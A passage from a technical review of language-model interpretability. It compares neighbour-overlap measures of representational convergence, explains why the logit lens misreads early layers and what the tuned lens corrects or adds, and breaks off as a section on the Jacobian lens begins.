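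After calibration, the trees in all 204 pairs overlapped more than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with capability. You et al. concluded that convergence extends to global structure. But the trees are mostly another measure of neighbour overlap, because a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi et al. found that such links made up about 88% of those that two models shared. The remaining links also overlapped more than expected by chance in at least 93% of pairs, but without an established trend.

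You and colleagues then weighted each shared link by how closely the two models agreed on its length. Tree and neighbour scores fell at similar rates. At one setting, which reduces a link's weight to 0.39 if the lengths differ by 10%, the neighbour score kept 39% of its original value. A setting ten times as strict left 6%. A stricter criterion inevitably lowers the scores, but their increase with capability also flattened. This supports the conclusion that models agree better on neighbours than on distances, although mismatches of about 10% would still leave the two representations broadly similar.

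### How close are the shared neighbours?

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1%, but they may not be very similar to the query. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles as its neighbours because the collection contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, kept the original 1,024 image–caption pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours among up to 15 million others. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with 10 neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

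When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the size of the collection, the overlap stayed stable. Among a million inputs, the trend with capability disappeared when they compared the 10 nearest neighbours but returned when they compared the nearest 1%. They concluded that images and text share broad categories but not fine distinctions, and that the local agreement reported by Gröger and colleagues is itself coarse.

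Their experiments on ImageNet photographs, with captions of up to 500 words, support this. Three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA between vision and language models. CKA between these models reached 83–92% of its value for pairs of vision models, but the rank correlation of all pairwise distances, which doesn't favour the largest directions, reached only 51–58% of its value for those pairs. Longer captions raised agreement at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

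The trend may also be levelling off. Koepke and colleagues tested newer language models that beat Llama-3-70B on at least one benchmark. They found that these models' alignment with vision models did not follow the earlier trend when they measured capability by reasoning or knowledge scores, but partly followed it when they used text prediction or common-sense completion.

Shi and colleagues agree that a larger collection makes the test finer, and attribute at least part of the drop in overlap to this change of scale. But a finer test doesn't always lower the overlap. They compared models on sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned images, always using 10 neighbours. As the sets grew, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it hardly changed between Pythia-410M models trained from different random starting points.

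## Why does the logit lens misread early layers?

Similarity scores can show that two hidden states are alike, but not what they encode. The logit lens decodes a hidden state into words by applying the model's final normalisation and unembedding. Training fits these two components only to final hidden states, so in the early layers of many models the decoded words repeat the input or look random, even if the hidden state contains information that the model uses later.

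### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020), a post on the forum LessWrong. The post decoded the layers of the largest GPT-2 (48 layers, 50,257-token vocabulary) as the model processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct continuation, "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final output was a comma, although the correct word was "billion".

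By the middle of the network, the model's final choice of token usually ranked near the top. The earliest layers gave either simple guesses or nonsense such as "Garland". The input token almost never ranked first, even right after the first layer. nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 turns its input into a prediction almost immediately and then refines it.

In a text that repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", the logit lens ranked the second "plasma" first only in the last few layers. nostalgebraist inferred that GPT-2 retrieves the word late. But the model might have represented the word much earlier in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode correctly, and the lens alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

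### The missing updates

The final hidden state is the current one plus all later updates:

$$h_L = h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k .$$

The model's real output and the output of the lens at layer $\ell$ are therefore

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k=\ell+1}^{L} u_k\Big), \qquad z^{\text{lens}}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell) .$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens sets the updates from all later layers to zero. It is exact at the last layer and omits one more update for each layer before that.

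The logit lens accurately shows what the model would output without the later layers, but researchers usually want to know what the hidden state encodes. The two can differ whenever later layers do more than refine a prediction that is already in its final form.

Belrose and colleagues found that the lens works reasonably well for GPT-2 but often fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM, OPT-125M and the GPT-Neo models. In one example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers, no interpretable words appeared before layer 21, even with a variant of the lens that nostalgebraist developed for GPT-Neo in 2021. This variant runs the model's last layer on the intermediate hidden state before decoding it.

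### Later updates that don't average to zero

If later layers add roughly the same vector in every context, the model's final prediction can depend on that constant, but the logit lens leaves it out when it decodes an earlier layer. Suppose that layers 11 to 20 always raise the comma's score by 4 and leave other tokens' scores unchanged. If we ignore normalisation, the lens at layer 10 gives the comma a score that is 4 too low in every context, which divides its odds relative to any other token by $e^4$, or about 55.

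To detect such systematic errors, Belrose and colleagues averaged the predictions over all positions in a large sample of text. Let $p(v)$ be the average probability that the final output gives to vocabulary item $v$, and let $q_\ell(v)$ be the average that the lens gives it at layer $\ell$. The bias of the lens is the KL divergence between the two averages:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q_\ell) = \sum_v p(v)\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q_\ell(v)} .$$

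Averaging removes the differences between contexts, so the measure captures only a general preference for some tokens over others. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the bias was around 4 to 5 bits, so the lens gave the tokens the model typically predicts average probabilities about 16 to 32 times too low ($2^4$ to $2^5$). For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B was 0.0068 bits, a factor of only 1.005.

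The contrast is partly expected, because training pushes the final outputs of both Pythia models towards the token frequencies of the same text but does not push an intermediate layer's decoded output towards them. GPT-Neo is also one of the models for which the lens works worst, so 4 to 5 bits may not be typical.

Belrose and colleagues conclude that decoded words do not show a belief changing in response to evidence, because the words shift in a predictable direction and a rational forecaster's beliefs should not. That is a good objection to reading the lens as a record of the model's beliefs. But low bias alone would not make a lens informative. An unbiased decoder could return the model's average prediction for every hidden state, which would reveal nothing about any of them.

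### Directions shared by the vocabulary

The unembedding has its own anisotropy. Each vocabulary item $v$ has an unembedding vector $w_v$. In the smallest GPT-2, Yamagiwa and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.518 between these vectors and their mean, which implies an average cosine of roughly 0.518², or 0.27, between the vectors of two random tokens.

A perfectly common component is harmless to the decoded probabilities. If $\bar w$ is the mean vector, $d_v$ is the deviation of token $v$ and $x$ is the normalised hidden state, the token's score is

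$$w_v\cdot x = \bar w\cdot x + d_v\cdot x .$$

The term $\bar w\cdot x$ is the same for every token, and adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) notes. The term does affect raw logits and cosines between hidden states and unembedding vectors, so researchers who compare those across layers should centre the unembedding first.

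The probabilities change if tokens' vectors have different components along a shared direction. Suppose that $x$ has a component of 20 along this direction, and that two tokens' vectors have components of 0.5 and 0.4. The direction then adds 10 to the first token's score and 8 to the second's, which multiplies the first token's odds against the second by about 7. The final layers may offset this difference, but the lens skips them.

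Token frequency behaves like this in GPT-2. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, studied the vector $b$ that the final LayerNorm adds after rescaling. If $\hat h$ is the hidden state after standardisation and $\gamma$ contains the learned scales, then

$$z = W_U(\gamma\odot\hat h) + W_U b ,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching coordinates. The second term doesn't depend on the hidden state, so the logit lens adds it at every layer. In the smallest GPT-2, its values had a rank correlation of 0.78 with word frequency. Removing $b$ raised the divergence between the model's average prediction and the word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83 in that model, but only to 0.17 in the two largest versions.

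The term $W_U b$ is a baseline for the lens, because the lens would decode it from a vector of zeros. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a 2026 LessWrong post, shows how much this baseline can matter. On 60 prompts, the median rank of the token that the smallest GPT-2 finally chose stayed between 1 and 43 at every layer tested. Subtracting the baseline worsened the median rank in the earliest layer from 43 to 910. Much of the apparent early prediction was therefore a preference for frequent tokens, although 910 out of 50,257 is still far better than chance. This is a small experiment by a self-described beginner, but it fits the results of Kobayashi and colleagues.

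The training algorithm may explain why unembedding vectors share a direction. In the gradient for the output vectors, the factors $\mathbf{1}[j=y]-p_j$ sum to zero across the vocabulary. With plain gradient descent, the updates from the output layer therefore cancel and leave the mean vector unchanged. The widely used Adam optimizer rescales each coordinate's step by the recent size of its gradients, so the steps need not cancel. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) attributes the collective shift of the vectors to this difference.

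Newer models vary widely in how similar their token embeddings are to one another. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) reports the mean cosine between token embeddings plus two standard deviations, which is 0.35 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.36 for Qwen 2.5 0.5B, but only 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.08 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Nearly all models with high values use weight tying, so their values also describe their unembeddings. In models without weight tying, a low value describes only the input embeddings and does not rule out a shared direction in the unembedding.

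### Early hidden states still encode the input

An early hidden state is the embedding of its input token plus a few updates. With weight tying, the unembedding contains the same vector, so the lens can return the input token even if the model is not going to repeat it. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, decoded Gemma-2-2B on a passage containing "musical chord into the intensities of its". The table shows the top tokens at two positions.

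| Layers | At "musical" | At "of" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 | musical | of, or a start-of-text marker |
| 7–13 | musical | lenker, ReusableCell, BoxDecoration |
| 14–17 | musical | lenker, various |
| 18–20 | musical | various |
| 21–26 | instrument | various, its, the |

Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, the decoded tokens switched at around layer 17 from matching the input to matching the next token. The depth of the switch varied between tokens in the same text. Lys and colleagues found similar transitions in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B by comparing hidden states with token embeddings. Belrose and colleagues had already found that the lens returned the input token as its top prediction in more than half the layers of BLOOM-560M and OPT-125M.

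Without weight tying, the logit lens can show noise in early layers instead of the input token. Guha found that a token's embedding and unembedding vectors are largely orthogonal in such models, so the input token has no advantage even when the hidden state is still close to its embedding. If the input token appears in one model's early layers but not in another's, the reason may therefore be a difference in the unembedding, not in how long the models retain their input.

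GPT-2 uses weight tying too, yet its input token disappears from the top of the ranking after one layer. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) finds that the shared matrix mainly serves the output. GPT-2's first layer may convert the embedding into a more useful form in one step, while Gemma's layers do so gradually. Some trace of the input token remains in GPT-2, where nostalgebraist found that it often kept a rank in the hundreds or thousands.

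Odd words such as "ReusableCell" among the logit lens's top predictions in early layers need not mean anything. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent dominate these predictions. The paper suggests this is likely because that group is by far the largest. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token picked at random would belong to it 98% of the time. A researcher who finds rare technical terms in early layers should compare their frequency with this baseline before concluding that the model starts with specialised concepts.

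### Representational drift

The logit lens can miss a next token that a hidden state already encodes if the state encodes it along a different direction from the token's unembedding vector. Suppose that layer 10 represents "Paris" as $(1,0)$ and the unembedding vector for "Paris" is $(0,1)$. The lens gives "Paris" a score of 0. If layer 11 adds the update $(-1,1)$, the hidden state becomes $(0,1)$ and the score rises to 1, although layer 10 already encoded "Paris".

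Belrose and colleagues looked for such changes in Pythia-12B by comparing the covariance matrices of each pair of layers. They flattened each matrix into a vector and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors, as CKA does with its matrices of dot products.

Two outlier dimensions that appear in layer 4 dominated the results. An artificial example with 768 coordinates shows why. If every coordinate has a variance of 1 in one layer and one variance rises to 900 in the next, the cosine between the two covariance matrices is only 0.07, even though the other 767 variances are unchanged. Between two later layers that both have the outlier, the cosine is about 0.999, almost regardless of the other coordinates. The raw comparison therefore exaggerates the change where the outlier appears and hides changes in the other coordinates.

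After Belrose and colleagues removed the two dimensions, the similarity declined smoothly as layers got further apart. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer.

This is good evidence that the distribution of hidden states changes shape with depth, but only indirect evidence that the same information moves to new directions. Covariance measures how much hidden states vary along each direction, but not what that variation encodes. For example, two layers could have identical covariance matrices even if the directions for "Paris" and "Rome" were swapped between them.

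*Senses Wide Shut* (2026) applied the logit lens and linear probes to models that process text, images and sound. In Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and OmniVinci, the logit lens found almost no trace of the correct answer at any layer, but the probes detected misleading input with 83–99% accuracy. The lens gave readable answers in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni and some other models. The comparison isn't exact, because the lens was used to find the answer and the probes were used to detect misleading input. But it shows that a linear probe can recover information from a model even when the logit lens gives no readable answer.

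### Rogue dimensions and the final normalisation

The final normalisation divides a hidden state by the typical size of its coordinates, so one extreme value shrinks all the others. For a vector with one coordinate at 60 and 767 of size 1, the root mean square is

$$\sqrt{\frac{60^2 + 767}{768}} \approx 2.4 .$$

The extreme value raises the normalization divisor from 1 to about 2.4, so the other coordinates end up about 2.4 times smaller. Subtracting the mean, as LayerNorm does, hardly changes this. If the other coordinates alone would favour one token over another by 120 to 1, this shrinkage reduces the odds to about 7 to 1. The lens then makes the model look less certain than the same coordinates would without the outlier.

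The extreme coordinate also contributes directly to the scores. After division it is still about 25, and the final normalisation multiplies it by a learned scale. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports weights from −1.10 to 81.50 for a Gemma 2 model. Gemma adds 1 to each weight, so the multipliers range from about −0.1 to 82.5. Leaving them out makes the lens incorrect, but including them can distort early layers. A coordinate that is small in the final layer and has a large multiplier will dominate the scores if its value is much larger in early layers.

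The distortion is greatest at tokens with massive activations. The largest value in Llama 2 7B, 2,622, alone raises the root mean square of the 4,096 coordinates to 41. Dividing by this shrinks a coordinate of median size from 0.2 to 0.005. Llama 2 removes these massive values before the output, so the distortion affects the middle layers but not the final one. Most readings at the end of a prompt are of ordinary tokens, which don't have massive activations but can still have outlier features.

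An outlier ("rogue") dimension does less harm if it has the same size in every layer, because the unembedding has adapted to it. Belrose and colleagues note that rogue dimensions tend to be unevenly distributed across layers, which could make the lens's text predictions worse than the rest of the hidden state would justify.

### Where does the lens work?

The logit lens is most reliable near the output, where few updates are missing. It also works fairly well in much of GPT-2. nostalgebraist offered two reasons why layers might share directions. Residual connections make it easy to pass a vector on unchanged, and weight decay encourages a model to spread a computation over many small steps. But BLOOM and GPT-Neo also have residual connections, so these can't explain why the lens fails there.

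GPT-2 seems to suit the logit lens partly because its first layer quickly moves the hidden state away from the input token. Its final LayerNorm also adds a vector with a frequency term, which makes early-layer predictions look more sensible, at least in the smaller versions. Llama models use RMSNorm, which adds no vector, so they lack this effect. Success in GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that the lens will work in a new model.

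Researchers still use the lens on current models, usually with restrictions. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), which studies how models choose between writing systems, considers only the last ten layers, where examples had shown words in Latin script. This avoids the worst readings, but it also selects layers that had already shown the expected result. The paper treats the words as a sign of what can be decoded, not as direct evidence of what causes the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, gives the same warning.

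Moving a hidden state into another prompt provides a more direct test. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that combines this test with the logit lens. In its example, the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower", in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, decodes to "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying it into the same layer of a prompt about the Colosseum changes the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". The hidden state evidently contains information that later layers use to produce "Paris". But the experiment copies the whole vector, including everything the lens can't read, so it does not show that the directions behind the decoded words caused the change.

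## What does the tuned lens correct, and what does it add?

The tuned lens is a logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. Belrose and colleagues designed it to correct two errors of the logit lens, which leaves out the updates from later layers and doesn't account for representational drift. The tuned lens matches the model's final output much better. But because it is trained to match that output, it can also produce words that the layer doesn't yet predict. These may be frequent tokens, if the hidden state contains little information about the output, or answers that the model only computes in later layers.

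### A bias and a matrix

The first correction adds a constant in place of the missing updates. If $b_\ell$ is a vector learned for layer $\ell$, the corrected logits are

$$W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell) .$$

Suppose again that layers 11 to 20 always raise the comma's score by 4. A suitable $b_{10}$ adds the missing 4 points in every context. It can't replace an update that differs between contexts, because it is the same vector everywhere.

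The bias also can't correct for drift. In the earlier example, layer 10 encodes "Paris" as $(1,0)$, but the unembedding vector for "Paris" is $(0,1)$. A matrix that swaps the two coordinates turns the first vector into the second, so the score rises from 0 to 1 when the hidden state encodes "Paris" and not otherwise. Adding a learned matrix $A_\ell$ gives the full formula:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell) .$$

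Belrose and colleagues call the pair $(A_\ell, b_\ell)$ the translator for layer $\ell$. They keep the model frozen and train each translator to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output $p$ and the lens's output $q_\ell$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q_\ell)\big] .$$

Every translator starts as the identity with a zero bias, so the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens before training. Training takes 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens. A full set of translators takes less than an hour to train on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

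The tuned lens keeps the unembedding fixed, mainly because this makes training easier. In the smallest GPT-2, a translator's matrix has about 590,000 entries, while a new unembedding for each layer would have 38.6 million. When Belrose and colleagues trained new unembeddings, they needed more steps and larger batches, and the perplexity was often worse. Fixing the unembedding also keeps the direction for each word the same in every layer's reading.

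### How well does it match the final output?

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens and the logit lens on 16.4 million tokens of separate text. The tuned lens had lower perplexity in every model family they tried, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens often fails. It also had much lower bias than the logit lens in GPT-Neo-2.7B.

*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports how often the top decoded token was correct at each layer of a 12-layer model. The table shows the results over 204,800 tokens.

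| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 4 | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| 7 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 10 | 29.5% | 34.9% |
| 12 | 39.0% | 39.0% |

The advantage is largest at layer 7 and disappears at the last layer, where no updates are missing. A decoder that always answered "the" might match the 3.5% at the embedding, since according to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, "the" makes up 4–5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

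The tuned lens's results don't seem to depend much on how it is trained. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, trained a lens for a Pythia model with a different optimiser and 100 million tokens of other text. The new lens's accuracy across layers correlated with that of the published lens at 0.94 to 0.99.

The tuned lens helps less at positions where the model's output means little. *LatentLens* (2026) trained translators on image tokens in four vision-language models. The share of interpretable readings rose by 1.8 percentage points in one model and fell in the other three. A likely reason is that such models don't normally have to predict the next token at image positions, so their output there is a poor training target. The translators also had only about 1.15 million image tokens to learn from.

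### Do translators work on other layers and models?

A translator trained on one layer would be useless on the next if the two layers used unrelated directions. Belrose and colleagues tested how well translators transfer by measuring a transfer penalty, the increase in cross-entropy (prediction loss) when a translator trained on layer $\ell$ decodes layer $\ell'$ instead. In Pythia-12B the penalties were mostly low, especially between nearby layers. They tended to be lower between layers with more similar covariance matrices (rank correlation −0.78).

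That correlation fits the drift account, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Penalties rise and covariance similarity falls as layers get further apart, so the two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Comparing only pairs of layers that are the same distance apart would be a better test.

The penalties were also higher when a translator from a layer with Pythia's two outlier dimensions decoded a layer without them than in the reverse case. This suggests that translators adapt to the outliers.

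*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) also tested the drift correction. It trained a single sparse autoencoder on the hidden states of all layers, with and without applying the translators first. If drift were the main reason the autoencoder's features are active at only some layers, translation should make them active at many more. The effect was modest, and one of the paper's measures moved in the opposite direction.

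Translators also transfer to fine-tuned models. Belrose and colleagues applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from LLaMA. On general web text, the divergence from Vicuna's final output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than with translators trained on Vicuna. On conversations, there was no significant difference. Chat training evidently preserved most of the directions that the lens uses.

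### A simpler map by linear regression

Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023) developed a similar method at the same time in *Jump to Conclusions*, using least squares to fit a matrix that predicts the final hidden state from an earlier one. The method has no bias term, although a coordinate with nearly the same large value at every token can act as one. It needs far less computation than the tuned lens, and they fitted it on a single position from each of 9,000 sentences.

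In the early layers of the 48-layer GPT-2, the top decoded token matched the model's final choice in 28–45% of cases. Maps fitted on Wikipedia also worked on news text and vice versa, with a loss of 5.5–8% in a smaller GPT-2.

Regression onto the final hidden state and the tuned lens fail differently when a layer holds little information. A regression with a usable constant term returns roughly the average final hidden state, and decoding that vector does not necessarily give the average output. The tuned lens is trained to match the output distribution directly. Neither team compared the two methods directly.

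### Does the lens rely on features that the model uses?

A trained decoder can pick up patterns that have no effect on the model. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues developed causal basis extraction, which finds the directions that matter most to the lens and then removes them from the model:

1. Take a direction $v$ and erase it from the hidden states, by setting their component along $v$ to its average over the dataset.
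2. Measure the influence of $v$ as the average KL divergence between the lens's output before and after.
3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence.
4. Repeat the search among directions at right angles to all those already found.
5. Erase each direction from the model's own hidden states at that layer, run the remaining layers and measure how much the final output changes.

The first step uses the average because setting a value to zero can disrupt a model even if the value carries no information, as with Llama 2's massive activations.

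At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens and a small one on the model. But even the directions that hardly affected the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits. That may be because the experiment erased each direction at every position in the text. Later layers can move information between positions, while the lens decodes each position separately.

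The variance of the directions may also explain part of the correlation. Erasing a direction along which hidden states vary a lot is likely to disturb both outputs, whatever the direction encodes. A comparison with random directions of equal variance would show how much of the 0.89 correlation remains after accounting for variance.

A direction could still affect the lens and the model in different ways, for example by making "dog" more likely in one and "cat" more likely in the other. Belrose and colleagues therefore also measured stimulus-response alignment. At a layer of Pythia-160M, they replaced a token's components along the ten most influential directions with those from another, randomly chosen text. The stimulus is the resulting change in the lens's output, and the response is the change in the model's output.

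Let $s_v$ and $r_v$ be the changes in the log probability of token $v$ in the lens and in the model, each minus its weighted average over the vocabulary. The alignment is

$$\frac{\sum_v w_v\, s_v\, r_v}{\sqrt{\sum_v w_v\, s_v^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_v w_v\, r_v^2}} ,$$

where the weight $w_v$ is the model's original probability for $v$. This is a weighted correlation, in which rare tokens count little. It is 1 if the lens and the model shift towards the same words in the same proportions.

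Alignment rose towards the later layers, and it was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Each lens had its own ten directions, so part of the difference may come from what the researchers replaced rather than from how well the lens decoded it.

Together, the two tests are good evidence that the tuned lens relies on information that later layers use, but they don't show that the layer already contains the decoded word as a prediction. For example, a direction in layer 3 might identify the current token as "United". Erasing it would lower the probability of "States" in both the lens's output and the model's, even if the model only derives "States" in layer 8.

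### Why frequent tokens appear in early layers

The training objective determines what the lens returns when a hidden state contains no useful information. Let $p_x$ be the model's output in context $x$ and $\bar p$ the average of these outputs over all contexts. For a lens that gives the same output $q$ everywhere, the training loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x\,\Vert\,q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x\,\Vert\,\bar p)\big] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\Vert\,q) .$$

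The first part doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is zero when $q = \bar p$, so the best constant output is the model's average output. More generally, the best output for any hidden state is the average of the model's outputs over all contexts that the lens can't distinguish.

The most probable token in such an average can be one that the model never ranks first. For example, if the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a different word in each of 100 contexts, and 0.05 to "the" in all of them, then each of the 100 words has an average probability of about 0.006, while "the" has 0.05. A lens that can't distinguish the contexts would rank "the" first in all of them.

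*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* observed this kind of pattern with the published tuned lenses. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens accounted for more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only 33% of the model's final predictions. Almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. The paper concludes that models begin with statistical guesses and refine them, because relying on word frequencies is the best strategy when context is lacking.

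That reasoning also applies to the lens. Its training likewise favors returning frequent tokens when the lens can't extract anything better, so the pattern would appear even if the first layer made no prediction.

The paper offers several reasons to think that the frequent tokens come from the model. The lens's average probabilities at each layer match those of the final output, so the lens doesn't exaggerate frequent tokens overall. But the averages would also match perfectly for a lens that always returned $\bar p$, so the low bias that Belrose and colleagues found doesn't prove that the lens extracts much from a hidden state. The paper also notes that frequent tokens dominate only in early layers, although all translators have the same training objective. The fallback would also produce this pattern, since later hidden states contain more information about the output.

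In a more informative experiment, the paper retrained the lens with the weight of "the" in the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" remained the second most common top prediction in Pythia's early layers. An ideal constant lens trained this way would give "the" only about a thousandth of its usual odds, so the token's frequency in the loss can't easily explain the result. But the other frequent tokens kept their full weight, and if their unembedding vectors share a direction with that of "the", a translator that raises their logits could also raise the logit of "the". It would help to know whether the retrained lens gave "the" any less probability.

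### Information that the model has not used yet

Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's outputs instead of the actual next words so that training wouldn't reward it for learning information the model doesn't contain. A translator can still learn something that the model only computes in later layers. For example, if "States" nearly always follows "United" in the model's outputs, a translator applied before the first layer can learn to map the embedding of "United" to "States".

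Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, found that linear maps can do this on a large scale. They identified small subsets of a model's weights that predict the next token from the current one alone, then fitted a linear map from the input embeddings to the output of each such subnetwork. To evaluate the maps, they correlated each token's surprisal (its negative log probability) with the value expected from word-pair frequencies.

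| Model | Embedding and unembedding only | With a linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.305 | 0.615 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.628 | 0.936 |
| GPT-2 small (retrained) | 0.680 | 0.921 |

In two of the three models, the map recovered most of the pattern without using any layer. Chang and Bergen conclude that the logit lens misses many intermediate predictions, while the tuned lens may report predictions that the model hasn't made. The second conclusion is more tentative because they fitted their maps to a subnetwork that makes only these simple predictions, not to the full model's output. The 3.5% accuracy at the embedding in *Darkness Visible* also suggests that actual tuned lenses may learn much less.

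The tuned lens's training objective can also hide disagreement between early layers and the final output, because it trains the lens to remove such differences. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, looked for puzzles on which an earlier layer disagrees with the final output, so it avoided trained decoders. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* repeats a related criticism, that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and show the final answer.

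Billa's experiments with steering vectors bear on whether a model is already using the information that the lens decodes. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to hidden states to change the output. Billa computed it by subtracting the average hidden state for other prompts from the average for prompts with a chosen answer. For five types of prompt in Gemma-2-2B, he compared the layer where each lens was most accurate with the layer where steering worked best. The table gives the effect of steering at the lens's most accurate layer as a percentage of the best possible effect.

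| Prompts | Layer chosen by the logit lens | Layer chosen by the tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 100% | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 100% | −2% |
| Sequences | 100% | 47% |
| Word forms and opposites | 99.7% | 88% |
| Geography | 0.1% | 100% |

The tuned lens detected the answers two to five layers earlier than the logit lens. It was a much worse guide to which layer to steer, except for geography. This fits the idea that the tuned lens finds information before the model has put it into the form that drives the output.

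The test favours the logit lens, though. Steering worked best in the last few layers, where an added vector goes almost directly to the unembedding, as it does in the logit lens. A failure to steer at an earlier layer may also mean that the difference between averages was the wrong direction to add. Two of the five steering vectors relied on only three or four prompts with the chosen answer.

### Controls for a trained lens

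Several controls could separate what a tuned lens reads from what it has learned to supply.

| Control | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Constant lens, with $A_\ell = 0$ | How well the average output does without any hidden state |
| Bias-only lens, with $A_\ell$ fixed as the identity | How much of the improvement comes from the average missing update |
| Hidden states shuffled between positions during training | What the training procedure yields when states and outputs are unrelated |
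| Hidden states shuffled only between positions with the same current token | How much the lens can predict from that token alone |
| Held-out text | Whether the lens has memorised its training text |

Lenses are commonly tested on held-out data. Belrose and colleagues did this, *What do your logits know?* (2026) used 16.4 million tokens from a separate part of the same dataset, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) used prompts that weren't in the training set. But a lens that returned only the average output would also do as well on new text from the same source as on its training text. Belrose and colleagues derived the bias-only lens as a step towards the full one, but they reported no separate results for it and no control with shuffled hidden states.

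Studies of probes, which face the same problem, show how to run such a control. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels between sequences and trained control probes on them, with the same capacity and training budget as the real probes. The control probes were only as accurate as position alone would allow, about 0.50, 0.24 and 0.18 on three tasks, while the real probes scored 0.94 or higher. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffled labels only among hidden states at the same position, so its control probes could learn each position's success rate but nothing else. A similar control for a tuned lens would shuffle its training targets among positions with the same current token. The lens could then learn typical continuations of "United" but nothing from the rest of the sentence.

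Belrose and colleagues ran a related control on the weights of a small Pythia model. They decoded directions from its weight matrices into word lists and scored each list by how similar its words were. They then repeated this after shuffling the matrices' entries. The shuffled matrices scored about 0.07 with the logit lens and 0.116 to 0.153 with the tuned lens. No real matrix scored above 0.116 with the logit lens, so the tuned lens's word lists from shuffled weights scored at least as high as the logit lens's best lists from real weights.

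In the paper's table, the gap between real and shuffled matrices was larger with the tuned lens for only five of the eight kinds of direction, although the paper describes it as consistently larger. A coherent list of words from a tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningful, unless random directions score lower.

A simpler check uses the last layer, where the logit lens must reproduce the model's output exactly. Billa found that the logit lens's accuracy on geography prompts in a Qwen model dropped to 0.002 at that layer, while the tuned lens scored 0.576. He attributes the drop to a mismatch with the final normalisation. Since there can be no mismatch at the last layer, a more likely cause is an error in processing the vectors, such as normalising them twice. The tuned lens would then have learned to compensate for the error, and without the logit lens for comparison,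 the error would have gone unnoticed.

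## Does the Jacobian lens read early layers better?

The Jacobian lens reads middle layers better than the logit lens does, but its readings of roughly the first third of a model are still mostly noise. Like the tuned lens, it multiplies a hidden state by a matrix before decoding. The matrix is computed from the model's own derivatives, so it isn't trained to predict the final output.

### An average of derivatives

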